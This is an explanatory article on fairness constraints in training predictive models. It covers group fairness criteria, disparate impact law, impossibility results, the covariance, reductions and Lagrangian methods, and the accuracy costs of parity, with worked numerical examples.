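# Fairness constraints in model training: how they work, what they cost, and whether their gains last in use

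## Group disparities, fairness criteria and the place of a constraint in training

A fairness constraint is a condition that developers add to the training of a predictive model so that its decisions or its errors differ less between groups such as women and men. Lenders, employers, courts and public agencies use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, and who is investigated for fraud. These models learn from records of past cases, and their decisions often favour one group over another. Computer scientists have worked on remedies since the late 2000s. Some remedies repair the records before training, and others adjust the finished model's output. A fairness constraint applies during training.

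Most tests of these remedies run on stored data. A developer trains a model with and without the constraint, then reports how much the gap between groups shrank on held-out records. It is less clear how much of that reduction remains once the system makes decisions about people. Answering that requires defining some terms, because "the gap between groups" can mean several quantities, and a model can close one while another widens.

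### From features to a decision

A bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. For each applicant it has a list of *features*, such as income, existing debt and postcode. A *classifier* turns these into a single score, and the bank approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, first computes a weighted sum of the features, θᵀx, where x stands for the features and θ for the weights. It then converts the sum into an estimated probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀx)). With a threshold of 50%, the bank approves applicants whose sum is positive. The decision boundary is the set of points where the sum equals zero. The sum is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and its size increases with distance from the boundary.

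Training finds the weights that minimize a *loss*, a total of the model's errors over past cases. This total does not distinguish between groups. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Through the Data Management Lens* that training therefore prioritizes accuracy on the majority and reproduces any bias in the records.

Leaving the *sensitive attribute* (sex, race, age or another trait that defines the groups) out of the features does not remove a disparity when other features carry the same information. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city, and a model that uses only addresses approves 70% of northerners and 40% of southerners. Group A's approval rate is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, and group B's is 46%. The rates differ by 18 points even though the model treats neighbours from different groups the same.

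Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features "redundant encodings" of the attribute. Redlining, in which lenders turned away whole neighbourhoods, is the familiar example. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) adds that months of online activity can encode group membership without anyone knowing it, and still have a discriminatory effect. So even if the postcode is deleted too, a model may still infer the attribute from other features. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, also point out that if earlier decision makers treated a group unfairly, a model that predicts their recorded decisions well will reproduce the unfairness, even without access to the attribute.

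### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Zafar and colleagues applied a legal distinction between two kinds of discrimination to classifiers. A decision process involves *disparate treatment* if it relies on a person's sensitive attribute. It has *disparate impact* if its outcomes disproportionately hurt or benefit people who share a value of that attribute, whatever information went into the decisions. Avoiding both is difficult. If a bank hides the attribute from its model, it avoids disparate treatment, but its decisions may still have disparate impact. If it then uses the attribute to even out approvals, it commits disparate treatment.

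In US employment law, the second idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The Supreme Court held that an employer could not require a high school diploma or a test score if the requirement disproportionately excluded black workers and had no significant relation to the job. In a claim today, the worker first shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the worker can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact.

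The statute contains no number. The usual one comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. In the EEOC (2024) text, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The text also hedges: a smaller gap can matter if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on few people. Researchers turned the guideline into the *p%-rule*, under which the lower group's rate of favourable decisions must be at least p percent of the higher group's:

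min( P(Ŷ=1 | A) / P(Ŷ=1 | B), P(Ŷ=1 | B) / P(Ŷ=1 | A) ) ≥ p/100

Here Ŷ = 1 stands for a favourable decision, and p = 80 gives the 80% rule.

The US government is moving to rescind the guidelines. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action on rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The 80% ratio can still be used as a measurement even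 if it is dropped as a legal standard.

In its opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Zafar and colleagues take a narrower view of disparate treatment. Their fairness constraint uses the protected attribute during training but never when the model decides about a person, and they regard that as enough to avoid disparate treatment. A court that adopted the Office's reasoning might well disagree.

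### The criteria in one table

The p%-rule uses only the decisions. Other criteria also use the outcomes, so they require counts of right and wrong decisions. In the invented example below, each group has 100 loan applicants, and the *base rate*, the share who would repay, is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. The last column gives an altered set of decisions about group B, for use later.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, altered |
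|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 72 | 45 | 45 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 12 | 45 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value of an approval | 90% | 90% | 69% |

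Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. For the original decisions, in the first two columns, the criteria come out as follows:

- *Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates, P(Ŷ=1 | A) = P(Ŷ=1 | B). The rates are 80% and 50%, so it fails. The ratio is 50/80 = 62.5%, which also fails the 80% rule.
- *Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, B) for y = 1 and for y = 0. In words, both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match. The true positive rates do (72/80 and 45/50). The false positive rates are 8/20 = 40% and 5/50 = 10%, so the criterion fails. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, covers only the true positive rate and holds here.
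- *Equal predictive value*, or predictive parity, requires P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, B): an approval must signal the same chance of repayment in each group. It holds, since 72/80 and 45/50 are both 90%.

So the same 200 decisions are fair or unfair depending on the criterion. Islam and colleagues catalogued 34 fairness notions, many of which combine the counts in this table in other ways.

Which criterion suits a case depends largely on how far one trusts the recorded outcomes. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity would rule out even a perfect classifier. In the table, a bank that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 80 in one group and 50 in the other, and so would fail the criterion. They also note that a lender could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Equalized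 odds avoids both problems, but it assumes that Y is correct. Zafar and colleagues think proportional outcomes are the better target when the training records consist of past decisions that may have been biased, and that error-based criteria fit better when one can tell which of those decisions were right. That division seems correct in principle, but much of the data falls in between. An arrest record, for example, reflects both what a person did and where the police were looking.

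### Why the criteria conflict

No model can satisfy all of these criteria at once when base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived from the definitions that FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR, where p is a group's base rate, PPV is the predictive value, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Two groups with the same PPV and TPR but different p must therefore have different false positive rates, as long as some favourable decisions are wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. They set three conditions: that a score of, say, 70% means a 70% chance of a positive outcome in each group, that people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that the same is true of people with a negative outcome.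 All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. An approximate version of the theorem shows that all three can nearly hold only if the data come close to one of those two exceptions. The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are computed, so it also applies to constrained models.

In the table, the factor p/(1−p) is 4 for group A and 1 for group B, and the false positive rates are in the same ratio, 40% to 10%. In the last column, approving 15 more of group B's defaulters removes that difference. Equalized odds now holds between groups A and B, and the approval ratio rises to 65/80 = 81%, just enough to meet the 80% rule. But the predictive value of an approval in group B drops from 90% to 69%. Full demographic parity would require 80 approvals in group B. At least 30 of them would go to people who default, so the predictive value would be at most 62.5%.

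The best-known real case is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Here a "positive" is a high-risk label, so a false positive harms the person who receives it. The news organization ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that the label had the same predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, supports both claims. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, equal predictive value and equal true positive rates, the equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Much of the disparity that ProPublica found therefore follows from the base rates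 and the criterion that Northpointe defended. This calculation doesn't show which criterion a court should care about, or whether the recorded rates are themselves fair.

### Three points of intervention

A developer who has chosen a fairness criterion can change the data, the training or the finished scores. Islam and colleagues classify these methods as pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, respectively. In practice, they differ mainly in when someone has to know which group a person belongs to.

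A developer can change the data by editing or resampling the records, or by *reweighting* them, so that some combinations of group and outcome count for more. This requires knowing the group of each person in the training records. The developer then trains the model in the ordinary way, and the finished model usually doesn't need to be given a person's group.

Developers can change the training by adding a fairness constraint, which caps a disparity while the weights are fitted, or a softer *fairness penalty*, which adds a term to the loss that grows with the disparity. Both require group membership for the training records. Some methods also require it for each new applicant, but Zafar and colleagues designed theirs to work without it.

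*Post-processing* leaves the trained model alone and changes its scores or thresholds. In the version by Hardt and colleagues, the developer needs a sample with scores, groups and true outcomes to work out the adjustment, and then needs to know every new applicant's group to apply it. Using group membership this way is disparate treatment by Zafar and colleagues' definition. If the bank in the table has only yes-or-no decisions to work with, the most accurate way to reach equalized odds is to reverse some group B decisions at random, approving about 34% of the refused applicants and refusing about 4% of the approved ones. The altered column shows the result. This equalizes the error rates by reducing accuracy for group B from 90% to 75%, without improving decisions about group A. A bank that has the underlying scores can set a separate threshold for each group, which usually loses less accuracy.

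The boundaries between the three stages are loose. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook chapter, places resampling between the data stage and the training stage, and classifies methods that directly edit a trained model's coefficients as post-processing.

### Four places to measure a disparity

A reported reduction in disparity also depends on which data was used to measure it. On the training data, the figure shows whether the optimization worked, but a model can satisfy the constraint almost exactly there by fitting chance patterns in that sample.

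*Held-out data*, which the developer sets aside from the same collection, guard against that, and most published results use them. The results still have sampling error, which is larger for error rates than for approval rates. With the 200 applicants in the table, the 30-point gap in approval rates has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. The 30-point gap in false positive rates has a margin of about 23 points, because group A contains only 20 people who would default.

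Data from another hospital, state or year provide a different test, because the population may differ (a *distribution shift*). The altered decisions pass the 80% rule with a ratio of 81%. Suppose a second city matches the first except that 30% of group B would repay there instead of 50%. With the same error rates, group B's approval rate falls to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%, and the ratio falls to 69%. The model has not changed and equalized odds still holds, but the system now fails the 80% rule.

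The last place is *deployment*, the use of the model in real decisions. Here the score is often only one input, as when, in an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a human expert receives risk estimates and then decides. Staff may override the model more often for one group than for another, so a disparity in the scores can grow or shrink before the final outcome. The EEOC guidelines focus on these outcomes. They call for employers to keep records of actual selections by race and sex, and the first check is on the "bottom line" of the whole hiring process. Approval rates are easy to compute from such records if the organization knows people's groups. Error rates are harder to compute. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot count its false negatives or directly observe the true positive rate that it equalized in development.

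## How a fairness constraint changes training

The p%-rule is easy to compute from a list of decisions, but training a model to satisfy it is hard. Training algorithms repeatedly make small changes to the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. They can't find such a direction from an approval rate, because the rate stays constant until an applicant crosses the decision boundary, and then it jumps. If a training step lowers an applicant's score from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, the bank still approves that applicant and the rate doesn't change.

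A second obstacle, according to Zafar and colleagues, is that the p%-rule is not a *convex* function of the weights. A convex function has only one valley, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point, but on a non-convex function it may stop in a valley that isn't the lowest. They therefore replaced the p%-rule with a quantity that is convex and changes smoothly.

### The covariance constraint

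The replacement is the *decision boundary covariance*, which measures how strongly group membership goes together with the score:

Cov = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ

The sum runs over the N people in the training data. For each person, zᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on the group, and θᵀxᵢ is the score, which stands for the signed distance from the decision boundary. The share of people in group 1 is z̄. With two groups, the formula simplifies to

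Cov = z̄(1 − z̄) × (mean score in group 1 − mean score in group 0)

So the covariance compares average scores, not approvals. If the groups are the same size and their mean scores differ by 0.4, the covariance is 0.1. Training then solves this problem:

minimize L(θ) subject to −c ≤ Cov ≤ c

L is the ordinary loss and c is the cap. The covariance is linear in the weights, so capping it keeps the problem convex, and a standard solver can find the weights with the lowest loss within the cap. The method also works for support vector machines, another common family of classifiers, including those with curved boundaries.

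*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the same constraint differently, in a form that shows its effect on the weights more clearly. The constraint limits how much the score can vary along the difference between the groups' average features. Suppose group 1 averages 2 more units of income and 1 more unit of job tenure than the other group, and c = 0. The weights must then satisfy 2 × θ(income) + θ(tenure) = 0. If income keeps a positive weight, tenure needs a negative one twice as large, even if long tenure predicts repayment. Training chooses the weights that satisfy this equation with the least added loss.

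The sensitive attribute enters only through z in the constraint, which is why the finished model can do without it.

Zafar and colleagues also turned the problem around:

minimize |Cov| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

Here θ* stands for the weights of the unconstrained model, and γ = 0.05 allows a training loss up to 5% above the minimum. The method was designed with the business necessity defence in mind, since an employer could fix the performance it needs and then make the disparity as small as possible. Setting γ = 0 is meant to give maximum fairness with no loss in accuracy, but for logistic regression it usually just returns the unconstrained model, because only one set of weights reaches the minimum loss. A finer version sets a separate loss limit for each person, which lets the developer guarantee that particular people keep a favourable decision.

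### Results on Adult and Bank

The main experiments used two public datasets. Adult contains 45,222 people from a US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. In the records, 31% of men and 11% of women do, so the women's rate is 36% of the men's. Bank contains 41,188 clients, and the task is to predict who signs up for a term deposit. The two groups compared are clients aged 25 to 60, of whom 10% signed up, and everyone younger or older, of whom 34% did. For each dataset, Zafar and colleagues trained logistic regression and support vector machines with a series of values for c. They averaged the results over five random splits, each with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing.

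Lowering c raised the p%-rule ratio on the training data, and the ratio was 100% when the covariance was zero. On the test data, the constrained models were about as accurate at a given ratio as models trained with an earlier fairness penalty by Kamishima and colleagues, slightly better on Adult and slightly worse on Bank. However, Kamishima's model requires each person's group as an input when it makes a decision. A third method, which resamples the records before training, never reached a ratio of 80%.

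On Adult, the constraint led the models to give the favourable prediction to more women and fewer men, while on Bank the models closed the gap only by withdrawing favourable predictions from the younger and older clients. The per-person limits prevented such withdrawals and led to more favourable predictions in both groups, but the models were less accurate at the same ratio. Zafar and colleagues also tried race on Adult, with a separate covariance for each of five categories. The smallest category, with 353 people, did not reach parity because it was too small to estimate the covariance well.

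They say the loss of accuracy is often small, but even a useless model can be highly accurate on these datasets. A model that predicts a low income for everyone is right about 75% of the people in Adult, and one that predicts no sign-ups is right about 89% of the clients in Bank. Both achieve perfect parity, since nobody gets the favourable prediction. Requiring parity can therefore lower accuracy by at most the few points by which a useful model beats these two.

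The paper also acknowledges that the relation between covariance and the p%-rule is "only empirically observed" and depends on the classifier and the data. A developer therefore can't set an 80% ratio directly, and instead has to train at several values of c, measure the ratio each time, and keep a model that reaches at least 80%.

### Zero covariance with unequal decisions

A model can meet a cap on the covariance between group membership and score and still accept the two groups at very different rates. Suppose a model accepts everyone with a positive score. Four people in group 1 score +3, −1, −1 and −1, and four people in group 0 score +1, +1, +1 and −3. Each group's mean is zero because one large score offsets three small ones of the opposite sign, so the covariance is zero and the model meets even the strictest cap. Yet it accepts 25% of group 1 and 75% of group 0.

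Adding the same amount to everyone's score changes the decisions and leaves the covariance at zero:

| Added to every score | Group 1 accepted | Group 0 accepted | p%-rule ratio | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% | 33% | 0 |
| +2 | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| −2 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Equal approval rates also don't guarantee a covariance close to zero, although Zafar and colleagues write that they do in a large enough sample. Suppose one group has scores of +5, +5, −1 and −1 and the other has +1, +1, −1 and −1. The model accepts half of each group, but the covariance is 0.5. Both figures would be the same in a sample with a million copies of each person.

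The covariance is a good proxy for the difference in approval rates when the two groups' scores follow the same distribution apart from a shift, because equal mean scores then imply equal approval rates at any threshold. Simple models on Adult and Bank presumably come close enough to this condition for the method to work, but the training procedure doesn't check whether they do.

### How far the stand-in drifts on real data

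Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, tested how much this matters. They proved that the covariance does not depend on the intercept, the constant that shifts every score in the table above. *Spectral Algorithms* had already noted that the constraint does not depend on the decision threshold. They also trained models on six datasets with the cap at zero, repeating each experiment ten times. On test data, they measured the gap in decisions and the difference in mean scores that the constraint should have removed.

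The table shows their results for Zafar's constraint on three of the datasets, with the unconstrained model first and the constrained one second. The CelebA task is to predict who is smiling from descriptions of celebrity photographs, and the Dutch census task is to predict who has a high-income occupation. The groups in all three datasets are men and women. The flexible models can have curved decision boundaries.

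| Data and model | Gap in favourable decisions (points) | Difference in mean scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 25 → 21 | 0.51 → 0.02 | 16% → 16% |
| CelebA, flexible | 20 → 17 | 0.46 → 0.02 | 15% → 15% |
| Adult, linear | 25 → 0 | 0.86 → 0.00 | 19% → 24% |
| Adult, flexible | 21 → 20 | 0.52 → 0.02 | 18% → 18% |
| Dutch census, linear | 17 → 3 | 0.59 → 0.03 | 19% → 23% |
| Dutch census, flexible | 16 → 13 | 0.50 → 0.07 | 19% → 20% |

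The constraint nearly eliminated the difference in mean scores in all six rows, but it substantially reduced the gap in decisions in only two. One of those two is the linear model on Adult, which closed the gap by predicting a low income for almost everyone, and its 24% error is what a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

Lohaus and colleagues attribute the failures of flexible models to their ability to change a few people's scores by a large amount. This equalizes the averages but barely affects the decisions, much like the +3 in the eight-person example. On Adult, the setting that controls the model's complexity affected the disparity more than the fairness cap did.

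SearchFair, the alternative proposed by Lohaus and colleagues, adds a convex fairness penalty to the loss. Without the penalty, the model favours one group, and a large enough penalty makes it favour the other. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap in decisions between the groups changes continuously with the penalty's weight, so some weight brings it to zero. SearchFair looks for that weight by repeatedly halving the range of possible weights and measuring the actual gap each time. On CelebA, the gap fell to 2 points with a linear model and 1 point with a flexible one, at errors of 19% and 17%. The groups' mean scores still differed by about 0.4 in these models, so a tight cap on covariance would have ruled them out.

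The guarantee limits the gap, up to sampling error, but doesn't ensure that the model is useful. On Adult, the linear version of SearchFair also ended up giving everyone the same prediction. On COMPAS, it reached a 3-point gap, but its error was 45%, compared with 46% for a constant prediction.

The best reply to Lohaus and colleagues is in their own appendix. In the main experiments, they chose each model's complexity settings for accuracy alone. When they instead chose the fairest settings among those with acceptable accuracy, the older constraints did about as well as SearchFair on most datasets, although the linear models on CelebA still failed. They object that this makes it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the improvement. The objection is scientifically fair, but a developer who only wants a model with a small gap may not care. In both versions, someone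 measures the actual decisions and rejects models that fail.

Other researchers have looked for better substitutes for the yes-or-no step from score to decision. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) traces the differences between these methods to the substitute each one uses. Zafar's covariance uses the score itself. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) keeps the step by using whole-number variables and derives a tighter approximation for the solver. For logistic regression, this formulation needs additional constraints to be valid.

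### Constraining error rates

The covariance above concerns approvals only. To equalize error rates, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, computed a similar covariance that counts only misclassified people. For false positives, each person contributes

g = min(0, −θᵀx) if the true outcome is negative, and 0 otherwise

so that a defaulter whom the model approves with a score of 2 contributes −2, and everyone else contributes nothing. The constraint limits the covariance between g and group membership. A mirrored version handles false negatives, and a developer can impose both.

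The new constraint is a difference of two convex functions, so the problem is no longer convex. Heuristic solvers usually handle it well but can't guarantee finding the best solution. The stand-in has the same weakness as the first one. If all eight people in the example were defaulters, the false positive rates would be 25% and 75%, but the contributions would add up to −3 in each group and the covariance would again be zero.

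Simulations in the paper show how constraining one error rate can affect the other. In one, the unconstrained model had 85% accuracy, false positive rates of 25% and 6% for the two groups, and equal false negative rates. As the cap tightened, the false positive rates converged, the false negative rates stayed equal, and accuracy fell. In another, one group was harder to classify, with a false positive rate of 33% against 8% for the other group and a false negative rate of 26% against 12%. Constraining one rate reduced accuracy only slightly but could widen the gap in the other, while constraining both reduced accuracy sharply. In a third, one group had more false positives and the other had more false negatives, and constraining either rate fixed both gaps.

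Zafar and colleagues also compared their method with the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. In their simulations, the two methods were about equally accurate when both could use the sensitive attribute at decision time. The constrained model lost roughly another 5% of accuracy when it avoided disparate treatment by not using that attribute.

### Fair training as a game

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) avoid stand-ins by leaving the learning algorithm alone and changing how heavily it is penalized for each mistake. They call this a *reduction* because it turns a fairness problem into a series of ordinary training problems. It works for any criterion that caps differences between average decisions, including demographic parity and equalized odds. It doesn't work for predictive parity, which averages over the people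 the model approves, because that set changes with the model.

The method is a game between two players. The learner picks a model and wants few errors. Its opponent sets a *multiplier* for each constraint, in effect a price on violating it, and wants the learner's total cost to be high. That total is

error + Σₖ λₖ × (disparityₖ − capₖ)

where λₖ is the multiplier for constraint k. A round goes as follows:

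1. The opponent raises the multipliers on constraints that the last model violated and lowers those on constraints that it satisfied with room to spare.
2. The multipliers change the cost of approving people in each group.
3. The learner trains a new model with these costs.

In the first round, the multipliers cancel out and the learner produces an unconstrained model. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a preset amount by changing strategy.

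Suppose the two groups are equally large, every mistake adds 1 to the loss, and the first model approves group A more often. To enforce demographic parity, the algorithm might set multipliers of +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. Approving anyone in A then adds an extra 0.2 to the loss, and approving anyone in B subtracts 0.2. If the model can use group membership, it should now approve members of A whose chance of repaying exceeds 60% and members of B whose chance exceeds 40%. If it can't, it has to apply a lower threshold to people whose features resemble group B's. If a gap in approval rates remains, the algorithm increases the size of the multipliers and retrains the model.

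The result is a mixture of all the models from the game. For each applicant, the system picks one model at random and follows its decision, so two identical applicants can receive different answers. A mixture can achieve better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than any single model, but a randomly chosen decision may be hard to justify to someone who was denied a loan. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also describe a grid search that tries many settings of the multipliers and returns one ordinary model. For demographic parity with two groups, the search has one dimension. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they consider too computationally demanding.

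The mixture provably has an error close to the lowest possible under the constraints, and it provably keeps disparities on new data from the same source within the cap plus a margin that shrinks as each group's sample grows. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best possible model for each set of costs, but practical algorithms only approximate that model.

On test data from Adult, COMPAS, a law school study and a Dutch census, the method matched or beat reweighting, relabelling and post-processing, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity. Almost all the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though the relative loss was largest on the Dutch data. In principle, the models don't need the sensitive attribute at decision time, but in these experiments every method had it as a feature, to make the comparison with post-processing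 fair. The results therefore don't show how the method performs when the law or a lack of data prevents the models from using that attribute.

### Multipliers and adversaries in neural networks

Retraining a large neural network from scratch in every round takes a lot of computation. The usual shortcut, called the *Lagrangian* approach after the name for a loss with multipliers attached, is to update both players a little at a time during a single training run. This runs into the problem described at the start of this section. Approval rates are flat almost everywhere as the network's weights change, so their gradient doesn't show how to adjust the weights.

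Cotter and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by using two versions of each rate. The actual gap in decisions, g, sets the multiplier. A smooth approximation, g̃, such as the gap in average predicted probability, tells the network which way to move. With a cap of ε, one update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η₁ [g(θ) − ε])

θ ← θ − η₂ [∇L(θ) + λ ∇g̃(θ)]

where η₁ and η₂ are step sizes and ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. Suppose the cap is 5 points, λ is 1 and η₁ is 0.1. On the current batch of examples, the network approves 62% of group A and 42% of group B. The gap of 0.20 exceeds the cap by 0.15, so λ rises to 1.015. The network then takes a step that lowers the loss and, with a weight of 1.015, the smooth gap. If the gap later drops to 3 points, λ decreases by 0.002 per update and the network can pay more attention to accuracy. A second multiplier guards against a gap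 in favour of B.

In Cotter's method, the smooth version of the constraint only guides the model's updates, and the multiplier keeps rising as long as the model's actual decisions break the cap. Zafar's covariance constraint has no such correction based on actual decisions. In experiments by Lohaus and colleagues, Cotter's method was the only competitor that matched SearchFair, with gaps of 5 points and 1 point on CelebA.

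This approach has weaker guarantees than the reductions method. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed the available algorithms and found none with guarantees for the general case, in which the loss and the constraints are non-convex, have kinks, and are estimated from random batches of data. They constrain the difference between the groups' average losses because it is continuous, but this is another stand-in, since two groups with equal average losses can have quite different approval rates.

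*Adversarial training* replaces the multiplier with a second model, the adversary. In the version that Islam and colleagues describe, the adversary learns to predict a person's group from the classifier's prediction and the true outcome. The classifier is trained to predict the outcome well while making the adversary fail. Equalized odds holds by definition if the classifier's prediction is independent of group among people with the same true outcome.

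An adversary can also fail because it is too simple. One that can only fit a straight line to the scores can't detect group membership in the eight-person example, because the slope of the best line is proportional to the covariance, which is zero. A more flexible adversary would learn that everyone with a score of +1 belongs to group 0. Zafar's constraint is thus roughly equivalent to training against the weakest possible adversary.

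### Constraint or penalty

With a fairness penalty, training minimizes L(θ) + w × disparity, where the developer picks the weight w in advance. Kamishima's method is an example, and companies including Google have also used penalties. For convex problems, the choice between a penalty and a constraint is mostly a matter of convenience. Zafar and colleagues point out that their constrained problem has an equivalent form with a penalty. The developer doesn't know the right weight for that form until they have solved the constrained problem.

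Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that neural networks are different, and that developers should use constraints for any requirement they regard as non-negotiable. They give a small example. Suppose x ranges from 0 to π/2, with cos x standing for the error and sin x for the disparity, which is capped at 0.5. The best choice is x = π/6, where the disparity is exactly 0.5 and the error is 0.87. No penalty weight w produces this solution when minimizing cos x + w sin x. If w is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the disparity is 1 and exceeds the cap. If w is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the disparity is 0, lower than the cap requires, and the error rises to 1.

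The example is less damaging to penalties than it looks. The simplest Lagrangian updates don't converge on it either, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier to reach the solution. Randomizing also avoids the problem. A system that picks x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half has an average disparity of 0.5 and an average error of 0.5, which beats the constrained solution. So the example matters mainly to developers who need a single deterministic model, which probably includes most of those working on lending or bail decisions.

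In a second experiment, on tuning, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, the Lagrangian approach hit the target 15 times. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement. They concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight, so the result shows that penalties are harder to tune but doesn't rule them out. The task also involved no groups, and it would be useful to repeat the comparison on an actual gap in approvals or errors.

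Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make developers easier to hold accountable. Others can check whether a model meets a cap of 5 points, and raising the cap to 8 is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight from 2.0 to 1.5 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning. This argument seems right, but it mainly supports writing down a target and testing against it, which a developer who trains with a penalty can also do. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit goals with no clear threshold between acceptable and unacceptable.

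They acknowledge that neither approach ensures that a limit met in training also holds on new data. For example, Lohaus and colleagues trained a flexible model on 5,000 defendants from the COMPAS dataset with Zafar's cap set to zero. On held-out defendants from the same dataset, the groups' mean scores still differed by 0.24, compared with 0.39 without a constraint, and the gap in decisions was 12 points rather than 20.

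## What can be proved about accuracy, samples and biased records

Some of the accuracy lost under a fairness constraint is due to the training method, but some is due to the population, and no method can avoid that part. Suppose two groups are the same size, 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan, and a bank can predict repayment perfectly. Without a constraint, the bank makes no errors. Under demographic parity, it has to approve the same share q of each group. At least |q − 60%| of its decisions about group A are then wrong, as are at least |q − 30%| of its decisions about group B. Whatever q is, these two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least 15% of all decisions are wrong.

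Every q from 30% to 60% can reach that minimum, but the choice of q changes who is affected by the errors. At 30%, the bank refuses half of the people in group A who would repay. At 60%, it lends to everyone in group B who would repay, and also to defaulters who make up 30% of the group. The 80% rule can be met with fewer errors, since approving 60% of A and 48% of B gives an error rate of 9%. Equalized odds requires no errors, because a perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups.

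### The price when prediction is imperfect

A real bank knows only the probability that an applicant will repay, so many of its close calls are wrong anyway, and reversing them adds few errors on average. If an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, refusing the loan adds 0.1 expected errors compared with approving it (0.55 − 0.45). If the chance is 95%, refusing adds 0.9. Menon and Williamson (2017) proved in *The cost of fairness in classification* that the accuracy lost to a constraint is essentially the sum of these added errors over all the decisions it reverses.

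They also worked out which decisions the most accurate constrained model reverses. For a cap on the difference in approval rates, it approves an applicant with features x if

η(x) > c + λ (g(x) − b)

Here η(x) is the chance that such an applicant repays, and c is the ordinary threshold, for example 50%. g(x) is the chance that someone with these features belongs to the group with more approvals, and b is that group's share of the population. The number λ increases as the cap tightens. The model is therefore stricter with people whose features resemble those of the group with more approvals. If the features include group membership, g(x) is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to one threshold per group.

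The accuracy lost to a fairness constraint depends on how well the features that predict repayment also predict group membership, which Menon and Williamson call alignment. In one of their examples, everyone has a single feature x, spread evenly from −1 to 1, and exactly the people with x above 0 have a positive outcome. If group A is everyone with x above 0, a model that satisfies exact parity gets at least 50% of its predictions wrong. That minimum falls to 17% if group A includes only the people with x above 0.5.

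A fairness constraint does not reduce accuracy if the unconstrained model already meets it. After that, each equal reduction in the gap between groups lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before, so closing the last few points usually lowers it the most. The proof covers gaps measured as differences in rates, but not the p%-rule.

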